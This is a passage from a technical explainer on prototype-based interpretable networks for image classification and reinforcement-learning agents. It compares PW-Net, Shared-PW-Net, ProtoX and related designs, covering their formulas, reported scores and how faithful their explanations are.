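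In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing. With a weight of 1 each, these two scores would add 10.891 points to the species' total. Chen and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet.

Training has three stages:

1. **Learning the grid and the prototypes.** Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Besides wrong answers, the training penalises photographs that have no cell close to a prototype of their own species, or that have a cell close to a prototype of another.
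2. **Prototype projection.** Until this point, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Projection replaces it with the nearest cell from any training photograph of the same species, so that a person can look at the corresponding patch.
3. **Adjusting the weights.** Only the last layer changes. Training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

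Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if no prototype moves far and the right species' score is well ahead. The required lead is $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$ points, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per species and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be about 14 to 16 points. The guarantee therefore covers only confident answers, and for the others one must measure accuracy after projection.

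Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard vision networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The prototype version was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in four, where the largest drop was from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%.

A survey of such networks, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the network's design, but the third depends on what the network has learned and could be false.

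### Replacing the last layer of a trained agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced PW-Net, which turns an agent that already plays well into one that acts by comparison. Many agents end in a layer that only multiplies and adds. If $s$ is the state (here, the image or images the agent receives), the black-box agent's output is

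$$\pi_{bb}(s) = Y f_{enc}(s) + b$$

where $f_{enc}$ is the encoder, meaning everything before the last layer, and $Y$ and $b$ are that layer's numbers. PW-Net keeps the encoder unchanged, throws away the last layer and puts a prototype layer in its place.

Each prototype in PW-Net is a complete scene rather than a patch, as in ProtoPNet, so the explanation has no heatmap to show which part of the scene produced the match. In the original design, a person picks the prototypes before training, although later versions learn them. The driving prototypes show a left turn, a right turn, a place to accelerate and a place to brake. In Pong, the agent takes in four frames at a time, so each prototype must also consist of four frames.

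Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the computation in four steps. The encoder first turns the state into a latent representation:

$$z = f_{enc}(s)$$

A separate linear map $h_{i,j}$ for prototype $j$ of action $i$ then produces a version of $z$ for that one comparison:

$$z_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(z)$$

The third step scores how close $z_{i,j}$ is to the prototype $p_{i,j}$, and the fourth combines the scores using weights $W'$ that a person has fixed:

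$$a'_i = \sum_{j} W'_{i,j}\,\text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j})$$

The separate maps matter because two scenes can be alike for one purpose and different for another. For example, an agent that takes a tight right-hand bend too fast needs similar steering to one that takes it slowly, but different braking. The map for the braking example can therefore depend heavily on speed even if the map for the right-turn example excludes it.

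The prototype has to go through the same steps as the current scene, or the two lists of numbers would not be comparable. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. There, each example passes through the frozen encoder and then through its own map. The maps change during training, so the prototypes' numbers change with them. When training ends, the program stores the final values and reuses them for every decision.

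### From distance to similarity

PW-Net takes its similarity formula from ProtoPNet. If $d^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers (subtract them, square the differences and add up), the score is

$$\text{sim} = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The logarithm is the natural one, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the scores are:

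| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score rises steeply near the prototype and flattens out far from it. Reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 points, but reducing it from 10 to 2 adds only 0.3. The value of $\varepsilon$ sets the highest possible score. Xiong and colleagues use 0.00001, which raises this maximum to 11.5.

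The similarity score is never negative. A scene that looks nothing like the example of a right turn scores near zero for that example, which counts neither for nor against turning right. A match counts against an action only if the prototype has a negative weight for that action.

### A steering decision, step by step

In Car Racing, a simulated car drives round a track that the agent sees from above. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). Suppose one example shows a right turn and has a weight of +1, and another shows a left turn and has a weight of −1. The current scene is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the right-turn example and 2 from the left-turn example.

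The similarities are 2.40 and 0.41, so the weighted sum is

$$(+1)(2.40) + (-1)(0.41) = 1.99$$

A steering value of 1.99 is outside the permitted range of −1 to +1. For steering, Borzillo and colleagues' variant of PW-Net uses the tanh function, which squeezes any number into that range. Since tanh(1.99) is about 0.96, the car steers almost fully to the right.

In words, the explanation would be that the car is steering hard right because this scene is much closer to the example of a right turn than to the example of a left turn. A reader can also tell from the squared distances how close the decision was. If both had been 0.1, the two scores would have cancelled out and the car would have gone straight.

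The car would also go straight if both squared distances were 100, but that scene would look like neither kind of turn, while the first scene looks like both. The steering is the same in both cases, so a person needs to see the individual scores to tell conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

Xiong and colleagues use the same pair of weights for their battery. The charging prototype shows low electricity prices, plenty of sun and an empty battery, while the discharging prototype shows high prices, little sun and a full battery. The difference between the current situation's similarities to the two prototypes determines how fast the battery charges or discharges. They fixed the weights by hand because learned weights could link each prototype to several actions. The prototype for a right turn might then also contribute to braking, and its label would no longer describe its effect.

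### Training by imitation

PW-Net learns by imitating the black-box agent, not from reward. The agent first plays the game while a program records each state and the action the agent chose. PW-Net then computes its own action for each recorded state, and gradient descent adjusts the maps $h_{i,j}$ to reduce the difference between the two actions. Only the maps change during training, while the encoder, the example scenes and the weights stay fixed. Researchers call this imitation learning or behaviour cloning, and also distillation when one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

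This takes much less training than building an agent from scratch, since most of the work went into the encoder. It also means that PW-Net copies the original agent's behavior, including its mistakes. If the black-box agent brakes too late, PW-Net learns to do the same, and its explanation for the late braking is an example.

A low error on the recorded states does not guarantee good play, because each action affects what the agent encounters next. A few small deviations could take it into situations the recordings don't cover. A fair test therefore measures both how often the two agents agree and how well PW-Net scores when it plays on its own.

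### What a person sees

At each step, a person can see the current scene, the example scenes and their scores. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the description that accompanies the code, gives an example from the driving game. The current scene is most similar to the examples for turning left and accelerating, so those two scores are high and the car does both.

The agent uses the same few examples for every decision, so a person can study them before it starts to drive. Attention maps can't be studied in advance because they don't exist until there is a frame. But having so few examples makes the explanations less specific. With only one picture of a right turn, the agent can explain a gentle curve, a hairpin and a swerve back onto the road only by how closely the scene resembles that picture.

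### Scores in Car Racing and Pong

Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performs no worse than black-box agents. The table below gives figures from two later papers. The Car Racing and Pong rows come from Borzillo and colleagues, who tested each agent over 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. The other four rows come from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026). In those four tasks, the agent receives measurements such as positions and speeds instead of images, and a rule, rather than a person, picks the prototypes.

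| Task | PW-Net | Black-box agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car Racing | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 218.41 ± 3.00 |
| Pong | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 11.94 ± 0.16 |
| Bipedal Walker | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
| Lunar Lander | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |
| Acrobot | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,980 ± 817 | 74,931 ± 838 |

In Car Racing, PW-Net and the black-box agent perform about equally well. Vamshi and Yang report a slightly different pair of scores, 220.72 for PW-Net and 219.56 for the black-box agent, but these are also nearly equal. Both pairs are far below the 900 points needed to solve the game, a threshold that Tang and colleagues' patch-selecting agent exceeded, probably because the game settings differ. If the settings are the same, PW-Net has only matched an agent that drives poorly, which would be a less impressive result.

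In Pong, PW-Net scores 1.22 points lower. This gap is more than four times the larger of the two margins, so it is probably not due to chance. It is small in practice, since the human-normalised score falls from about 92% to 89% using the reference scores given earlier.

There is also less evidence for the Pong result than it seems, because both tables appear to report the same measurement. Vamshi and Yang list a PW-Net score of 10.72 ± 0.26 and explain that they took it from the original paper because they could not reproduce prototypes chosen by people. Borzillo and colleagues list the same score and margin, so they almost certainly copied it too.

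Borzillo and colleagues also measured how closely PW-Net copies the original agent. In Pong, the two agents chose the same action 88.93% of the time. Some disagreements must be harmless, because several of the game's six actions move the paddle in the same direction. In Car Racing, the mean squared difference between the two agents' actions was 0.06. A variant with trainable prototypes scored 219.35 but had a larger difference of 0.44, so equal scores don't show that two agents drive the same way.

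Xiong and colleagues' results are less favourable. They tested four versions of their energy system, giving the prototype agent one example for each of four actions. In three versions, it earned about as much as the black-box agent (23.63 against 24.44, 15.69 against 14.70, and 7.48 against 7.66). In the version with both kinds of storage and all their running costs, it earned 40% less (7.43 against 12.42). Four examples may be too few for this version, which is the hardest. The agent doesn't use images, but its prototype layer works in the same way, so the result is a reason to doubt that prototype agents generally perform as well as black-box agents.

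### The dispute over what to call it

Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design" because the agent has to use the prototypes to reach a decision. Xiong and colleagues call their version "pre-hoc", meaning the opposite of post-hoc. Vamshi and Yang write that PW-Net provides "post-hoc interpretability", but a page later they call prototype networks in general inherently interpretable by design.

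Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Borzillo and colleagues list Mott and colleagues' attention agent among the post-hoc methods, as do Vamshi and Yang, even though the agent was trained with its attention module from the start. Readers therefore cannot rely on a label alone to tell how an explanation relates to a decision.

The argument for calling the method "post-hoc" is that a separate procedure learns the prototypes after the black-box agent has been trained, without using the reward. *ProtoX* (2022) also learns prototypes by imitating a trained agent, and it presents the result as a post-hoc explainer.

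The argument for calling a PW-Net interpretable "by design" is that it cannot produce an action without its prototype layer, regardless of the order in which its parts were trained.

The second argument is stronger, as long as PW-Net is the agent that drives the car or plays the game. If the original agent keeps playing and PW-Net only explains its actions, PW-Net is a stand-in model of the kind that Rudin criticises. In Pong, it would choose a different action from the original agent about one time in nine, and would then explain a move that the original agent did not make. When PW-Net itself plays, these differences affect its score but do not make its explanations false.

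*This State Looks Like That* avoids the black-box agent altogether. Its agent, ProtoSAC, learns its prototypes and its behaviour together from reward. Each prototype has its own distribution of actions, and the agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the current situation is to each prototype. On eight control tasks, ProtoSAC matched the standard version of the same learning algorithm. Its explanations are not post-hoc in the sense of being added after training, but a reader still has to trust the similarity scores.

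### Which step is faithful

PW-Net's last step, from the similarity scores to the action, is faithful by construction. The action is a sum of the scores, using weights that a person chose, and is sometimes passed through a fixed function such as tanh. Anyone can redo the arithmetic or work out what the agent would have done with different scores. In the steering example, the car would have gone straight if the right-turn score had been 0.41 instead of 2.40.

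The step from the scene to the scores has no such guarantee. The encoder is the same opaque network as before, and PW-Net does not explain why the encoder places two scenes close together. A person who sees the current frame beside the example will look for a resemblance and usually find one, such as the same bend in the road. But the agent compared two lists of numbers, which may be close because of something else in the picture.

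A prototype explanation could mislead viewers in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues found that conventional agents depended on the opponent's paddle. A PW-Net wrapped around such an agent would keep its encoder and probably its dependence on the paddle. The explanation would show two frames with the ball in a similar place, and the viewer would naturally conclude that the ball was the reason for the move.

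The scores could even be just another form of the black-box agent's raw steering output. Suppose that output is +1 in the right-turn example and −1 in the left-turn example. Because the black-box agent's last layer was linear, a linear map can compute twice its output from the encoder's numbers. The squared distance to each example is then four times the squared difference between the black-box agent's current output and its output in that example. If its current output is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the similarity formula and the tanh function give 0.17, 0.53 and 0.96.

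A PW-Net could imitate the old agent passably with maps that only repeat the old agent's action. "This scene resembles the right-turn example" would then mean only that the old agent would have turned right in both scenes. No published test shows that trained PW-Nets work this way, but imitation training rewards only matching actions, so it doesn't favour maps that compare the road over maps that repeat the old agent's action.

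## Where the prototypes come from

A prototype has to show a situation people recognise and give the agent something useful to compare the present scene with. Kenny and colleagues let people choose the prototypes. In a driving game, people can easily find frames of a left turn and a right turn. Choosing is much harder in Humanoid Standup, where the agent uses 17 controls to try to get a simulated body up from the floor and each state is a long list of measurements. Few people could look through such lists and pick the one that best represents a push from the left hip.

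An alternative is to learn the numbers in each prototype during training. The simplest version of this approach has produced prototypes that nobody can interpret and agents that drive badly.

### Two ways that learned prototypes can fail

*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) describes an agent whose prototypes are states of a simulated robot, each with an action attached. The agent blends the actions of the prototypes closest to its current state. Every prototype has to be a state the robot has been in.

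To measure this rule's effect, Akrour and colleagues dropped it and let gradient descent adjust the prototypes freely, using PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. At first, no run produced a working gait. They then added a constraint that kept the agents exploring for longer, and in each of four walking tasks at least one of the two new versions outscored the original agent. But many of the prototypes no longer showed possible states. For a two-legged running robot, some had body parts passing through each other or pointing in unnatural directions, and the researchers could not relate these prototypes to how the robot moved. They expect the same problem with images, where free adjustment would turn a driving scene into a picture no person could interpret.

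Borzillo and colleagues ran into the other problem when they made PW-Net's prototypes trainable. One version projected the prototypes onto recorded states only at the end of training, and another did so regularly during training. The table compares both versions with the original PW-Net and with the team's own design, Shared-PW-Net. Scores are averaged over 15 random seeds, with 30 episodes per seed.

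| | Car Racing score | Squared error in copying actions | Pong score | Same action as black box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-box agent | 218.41 ± 3.00 | – | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – |
| PW-Net, hand-picked prototypes | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 88.93% |
| PW-Net, trainable, projected once | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 343.80 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 84.84% |
| PW-Net, trainable, projected regularly | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 2.88 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 81.73% |
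| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 88.08% |

Making the prototypes trainable roughly halved the score in Car Racing. The error was 343.80, which means that the outputs were typically off by about 18. Steering only ranges from −1 to +1, so some outputs must have been far outside the permitted range. Regular projection removed most of this error but did not improve the score.

Trainable prototypes alone don't account for the drop to about 112. Both variants also replace PW-Net's separate maps with a single one and make the last layer's weights trainable. Shared-PW-Net makes all of these changes too, and it drives as well as the black-box agent.

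### A shared pool of prototypes

In PW-Net, each prototype belongs to one action. Shared-PW-Net instead keeps its prototypes in a common pool, an idea that Borzillo and colleagues took from an image classifier called ProtoPool. Each action has a fixed number of slots, and each slot takes one prototype from the pool. The best version for Car Racing has six prototypes in the pool and two slots for each of the three actions (steering, accelerating and braking).

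As with Tang and colleagues' choice of image patches, gradient descent can't easily learn which prototype to put in a slot. Each slot therefore starts with a blend of all the prototypes, and training gradually turns the blend into a choice. The network learns a number $q_i$ for each prototype in the pool, and a formula known as the Gumbel-Softmax converts these numbers into weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((q_i + \eta_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left((q_m + \eta_m)/\tau\right)}$$

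Here $\eta_i$ is random noise, which makes the network try different assignments, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on the prototype with the highest number. Suppose a slot has the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three prototypes. Ignoring the noise, the weights are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 when $\tau$ is 1, and 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 when it is 0.1. When $\tau$ is 0.001, the first prototype gets almost all the weight. Borzillo and colleagues lower $\tau$ from 1 to 0.001 over 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

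An action could otherwise fill all its slots with the same prototype. A penalty discourages this by comparing the lists of weights for each pair of the action's slots. It is highest when both slots hold the same prototype and zero when they hold different ones.

The prototypes also need starting values. For each action, Borzillo and colleagues collect the states in which the black-box agent took that action. In Car Racing, where the agent can steer and brake at once, they collect the states in which it used a control more strongly than average. They then use K-means clustering to sort these states into as many groups as the action has slots, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate for a starting prototype.

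A group's centre is an average, so it does not correspond to any real scene, and training then moves it further. So after the first ten epochs, the program projects each prototype onto the nearest recorded state every second epoch. The rest of the network can then adapt to the prototypes people will eventually see.

Shared-PW-Net's Pong score of 13.03 slightly overstates its typical performance, because it is the best score from eight configurations, which averaged about 12.5. Even the lowest, 11.84, was higher than the score of the PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes.

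Borzillo and colleagues credit both the slots and the clustering for this success, but their results mostly support the slots. With six prototypes, two slots per action and random starting values, Shared-PW-Net still scored 219.05 in Car Racing. Clustering helped more with four prototypes, raising the score from 211.48 to 219.20, and with eight, raising it from 214.30 to 219.09. In Pong, it helped in two of the four configurations and hurt in the other two. Clustering seems useful mainly as protection against poor starting values.

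The shared pool makes the explanations harder to read. In a version with six prototypes and three slots per action, two right-turn scenes and one left-turn scene filled the slots for steering. The right-turn scenes also filled slots for braking, and the left-turn scene filled one for accelerating. Borzillo and colleagues take this to mean that the car slows down before curves and speeds up where the road is fairly straight. That is plausible, but someone who sees a match with a right-turn scene can't tell from the picture whether it made the car steer, brake or both.

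Replacing the separate maps with a single one also has a drawback, because the current scene then has only one distance to each prototype. Two scenes can no longer be treated as similar for steering but different for braking.

### Choosing the prototypes before training PW-Net

In 2023, Shared-PW-Net removed the need to pick prototypes by hand. Vamshi and Yang do not cite it, and they describe their later method, principal prototype analysis, as among the first to find prototypes for agents automatically. They add a separate stage that finds the prototypes before PW-Net is trained to use them.

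Building the prototypes starts with running the black-box agent and recording its encoder's output and its action at each step. Each recorded state then gets a class based on the agent's action. In Car Racing, the classes are accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, and each state gets the class of its strongest action. A state where the car brakes hard while turning gently is therefore classed only as braking.

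A small network $h$ with a single layer then turns each encoder output $z$ into a list of 50 numbers. Two losses guide its training. The proxy-anchor loss gives each class a proxy, a movable point that represents the class. If $d(z,p)$ is the distance between $h(z)$ and proxy $p$, the loss is

$$L_{PA} = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{p \in P^+} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{z \in Z_p^+} e^{\alpha(d(z,p) - \epsilon)}\Big) + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{z \in Z_p^-} e^{-\alpha(d(z,p) - \epsilon)}\Big)$$

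where $P$ contains all the proxies and $P^+$ those whose class occurs in the current batch of data. $Z_p^+$ contains the states that belong to the proxy's class, and $Z_p^-$ contains the rest. The left half grows when a state is far from its own proxy, and the right half grows when a state is close to another class's proxy. A large $\alpha$ makes the worst-placed states count most, and $\epsilon$ sets a margin. (The published formula has the signs of the two exponents the other way round, which would push states away from their own proxies. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.)

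The proxy-anchor loss alone could pull the classes apart in a way that ignores how the states relate to each other. The manifold loss is there to preserve those relations. It assumes that the encoder's outputs lie near a curved surface that is almost flat over short distances. Around a given state, the method builds a flat patch with three dimensions by adding neighbours one at a time. It keeps a neighbour only if the patch can still reproduce all its points to a 90% standard. The similarity of another state to this one depends on its distance $o$ from the patch and its distance $p$ along it:

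$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

With $N_\alpha = 4$ and $N_\beta = 0.5$, values that Vamshi and Yang used in their tests, a state one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71. A state one unit away from the patch itself has a similarity of only 0.06. Averaging the results for both directions gives $s_{ij}$, the similarity of states $i$ and $j$, and the loss is

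$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sum_{i,j}\big(\delta(1 - s_{ij}) - \lVert h(z_i) - h(z_j)\rVert\big)^2$$

Vamshi and Yang set $\delta$ to 2. The two states start equally far away. If the similarities are the same in both directions, the network should place the state that is on the patch 0.59 units away and the state that is off it 1.88 units away.

After 200 epochs, the method takes a running average of each proxy's position and picks the recorded state closest to that average. This produces one prototype per class, each a state the agent was actually in. PW-Net then trains with these prototypes fixed, as it would with hand-picked ones.

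| Task | Principal prototype analysis | PW-Net | PW-Net, trainable prototypes | K-means centres | Black-box agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | −10.23 ± 2.20 | −1.56 ± 0.81 | 219.56 ± 0.85 |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | −19.47 ± 2.49 | 12.07 ± 0.39 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 197.85 ± 52.19 | −105.68 ± 0.54 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
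| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 131.01 ± 89.52 | −423.41 ± 97.85 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | – | – | −85.54 ± 3.37 |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,113 ± 840 | 74,980 ± 817 | – | – | 74,931 ± 838 |

Only two of the six tasks, Car Racing and Pong, use images. The automatically chosen prototypes did not lower the agent's reward in any of the six, and in Pong the agent scored nearly three points more than the black-box agent it had learned to imitate. Vamshi and Yang suggest that comparing scenes with representative examples helps an agent generalise, but they don't test this explanation separately.

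They also write that their method and PW-Net differ only in how the prototypes were chosen. That can't be quite right for the two image games, because they took PW-Net's scores for those from the original paper. The comparison is better controlled in the other four tasks, where a simple rule picked PW-Net's prototypes. (The paper describes this rule both as averaging each class and as taking the recorded state closest to an idealised action.) In three of these tasks, the two methods' scores are within each other's margins of error, and in Bipedal Walker the gap is only slightly larger. This is weak support for the extra geometry, which takes about seven hours to compute, or two with parallel processing.

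The very poor results in the K-means column are puzzling if PW-Net works with class averages, because with one group per class, the centre that K-means finds is the class average.

In Car Racing, Vamshi and Yang's version of PW-Net with trainable prototypes also scored far lower than Borzillo and colleagues' version, at −10.23 compared with 112.05, although both teams started from the same pre-trained driving agent. The two versions may well have been trained differently. Their Pong scores are close, at 8.64 and 8.85, and neither team got the simple approach to work well.

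More prototypes do not always help. In Bipedal Walker, the reward rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off, but in Pong it rose and then fell. Vamshi and Yang attribute the fall to noise from encoding the images. Borzillo and colleagues saw no clear decline in Pong between six and ten prototypes, so the effect may be specific to one method or start only with more prototypes.

Vamshi and Yang also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each Car Racing prototype represented its action. The automatic and hand-picked prototypes got similar ratings for accelerating, and people slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. Automatic selection seems to make the prototypes slightly less readable in a game where picking them by hand is easy. The same comparison isn't possible in Humanoid Standup, which has no hand-picked prototypes.

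### Learning prototypes from reward

PW-Net and its variants imitate an agent that can already play. Akrour and colleagues object to imitation partly because small deviations from the original can build up. They add that a simple agent may do better with a different strategy, such as crawling where a more complex agent would run. The objection applies less to PW-Net, because it keeps the original agent's encoder and so is hardly a simple agent.

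Their own agent learns from reward alone. Each prototype consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a weight $c_i$. In state $s$, the agent's average action is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = c_i \exp\left(-\kappa \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2\right)$$

where the constant $\kappa$ determines how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero. If one prototype has $w_i = 3$ and the others are too far away to matter, the agent takes 75% of that prototype's action. If the only non-negligible $w_i$ is 0.01, the agent does almost nothing.

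The default action also indicates when a situation is unfamiliar, because it then gets nearly all the weight. In the earlier steering example, PW-Net's car went straight both when the scene resembled two opposite turns and when it resembled neither. Here, the default action's share of the weight would distinguish the two cases.

Because the prototypes must be real states, gradient descent cannot choose them. On every second update, the program tries to swap some of them for states the robot has recently visited. It tends to discard prototypes that are seldom active and choose candidates far from the existing ones. It compares many random combinations and keeps the one in which a typical state is close to only one prototype, but rejects any swap that would change the agent's behaviour too much. It also tries deleting each prototype in turn.

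With ten prototypes, the agent learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, using 28 measurements as input. It had 378 adjustable parameters, compared with 6,544 in the neural network it was tested against. With the largest number of prototypes tested (20 or 40, depending on the task), it outscored PPO on five of seven tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number (5 or 10), which Akrour and colleagues prefer because a person can inspect so few, it scored lower than both algorithms on all seven. On one task, the agent never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

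Training also seems to need more prototypes than the finished agent uses. In a task with a hopping robot, the agent relied mainly on three of its ten prototypes. One pushed the robot off the ground, another turned its ankle in the air and the third landed it. When Akrour and colleagues allowed only about three prototypes from the start, the robot could at best learn not to fall over.

The agent compares states by the plain distance between their measurements. Akrour and colleagues leave images to later research because the pixel distance between two frames is a poor guide to whether they require the same action.

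ProtoSAC, the other agent that learns its prototypes from reward, appeared in *This State Looks Like That* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It builds prototypes into soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. Each prototype stands for a cluster of similar states and has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of actions, centred on the preferred action. The curve's width indicates how much the action may vary.

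Mixing such curves can lead to different behaviour from adding up similarity scores. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the scene is equally similar to one prototype for swerving left and another for swerving right. The two swerves would cancel out in PW-Net's weighted sum, and the car would hit the obstacle. A mixture of two narrow curves gives a high probability to both swerves and a low one to driving straight on, so the car would probably swerve if the agent drew its action from the mixture instead of averaging the centres.

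ProtoSAC matched ordinary soft actor-critic on eight tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. Those two tasks normally give the agent measurements such as angles and speeds rather than images. The result is therefore encouraging for learning prototypes from reward, but it is probably not evidence that the approach works when the agent must also learn to interpret images.

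### Visual similarity and scenario similarity

In a Super Mario game, the player has to jump over both pipes and holes, even though they look different. Two consecutive frames can look almost identical, yet the agent runs in one and jumps in the next. *ProtoX* therefore distinguishes visual similarity from scenario similarity, where the agent takes the same action for similar reasons.

The ProtoX explainer learns visual similarity first, with an encoder of its own and not the agent's. For each recorded frame $s$, the method picks three others. The frame $s^+$ is close in time and received the same action, $s^-$ is close in time but received a different action, and $s^{--}$ comes from another part of the game. If $D$ is the squared distance between two encoded frames, training reduces

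$$\max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s,s^-) + m_1,\, 0\big) + \max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s^-,s^{--}) + m_2,\, 0\big)$$

The left half is zero once $s$ is closer to $s^+$ than to $s^-$ by at least the margin $m_1$. The right half is zero once $s^-$ and $s^{--}$ are further apart than $s$ and $s^+$ by at least $m_2$.

The encoder then stays fixed, and ProtoX learns scenario similarity with one more layer, a matrix $A$. Training penalises $\lVert A^\top A - I\rVert^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If this penalty were zero, the layer could only rotate or mirror the encoder's output, so the distances between frames would not change. A stronger penalty therefore preserves more of the encoder's visual similarity. In one example, the 30 recorded frames closest to a jump over a hole all showed similar jumps before this layer, but included jumps over a green pipe after it.

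ProtoX learns its prototypes by imitating 30,000 recorded actions and projects them onto real frames every 25 epochs. Many prototypes end up on the same frame, so the program merges the duplicates and combines their weights. For one Mario level, it started with 350 prototypes and kept 17. It kept 12 for the other level, 33 for Pong and 42 for Seaquest.

ProtoX chose the same action as the original agent in 93% to 96% of test frames across the four games. A black-box network that imitated the same recordings matched the agent about three percentage points more often on average. These figures may be high partly because the agent repeats one action for long stretches. In frames where the agent had just changed its action, agreement was 84% in Pong, 87% in Seaquest, and 94% and 89% in the two Mario levels.

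*ProtoX* measures only this agreement, not the score the explainer would get by playing. This omission matters less for ProtoX than for PW-Net, because ProtoX is meant to explain another agent, not replace it.

*ProtoX* also describes an attempt to diagnose a deliberately bad agent, which never jumps and runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal frame with a prototype from the start of the level, where the way ahead is clear. Covering parts of the prototype and measuring the change in similarity suggested that only the sky mattered to the match. *ProtoX* concludes that the agent made its mistake because it looked only at the sky. But ProtoX's own encoder determines the similarity, so the test shows what ProtoX relied on, which may differ from what the agent relied on.

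Even a real, recognisable frame can fail to explain an action. The Seaquest agent had learned to fire at enemies before they appeared, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting with no enemy in view. A viewer would need to know the game well to work out why.

### The choices side by side

| Design | How the prototypes are chosen | When | Loss of reward | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
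| PW-Net | A person picks them | Before imitation | None in Car Racing, about one point in Pong | Yes |
| PW-Net with trainable prototypes | Gradient descent, then nearest recorded state | During imitation | About half or more in Car Racing, two to three points in Pong | Yes |
| Shared-PW-Net | Gradient descent from a shared pool, with regular projection | During imitation | None | Yes |
| Principal prototype analysis | A separate network, then nearest recorded state | Before imitation | None | Yes, in two of six tasks |
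| ProtoX | Gradient descent, regular projection and merging | During imitation | Not measured | Yes |
| Mixture of interpretable experts | Search among visited states | While learning from reward | Some on every task with few prototypes | No |
| ProtoSAC | Learned together with the policy | While learning from reward | None reported | Probably not |

The rewards are a poor measure of whether a design has found good prototypes. PW-Net's maps may do little more than repeat the old agent's action, so even a badly chosen prototype might not lower the reward. A simple check would be to use randomly picked recorded states as PW-Net's prototypes and see how much the reward falls. Neither Borzillo and colleagues nor Vamshi and Yang report such a check.

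## Whether a prototype means what it appears to mean

A prototype network measures similarity as the distance between two vectors in its encoder's latent space, while a person reading the explanation compares two pictures by eye. Training rewards correct answers or matching actions, which doesn't require these two kinds of similarity to agree.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a prototype's apparent meaning can differ from its actual one, using clip art of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A network that only has to tell the happy scenes from the sad ones can manage with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. When the network matches one sun with another, the explanation looks sensible, but the viewer is wrong to think the prototype stands only for suns. The mistake becomes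 obvious only when the network matches a dog with a sun.

Conversely, two pictures that look the same to a person can be far apart in latent space, because the encoder responds to a difference that people miss.

### Compressed photographs

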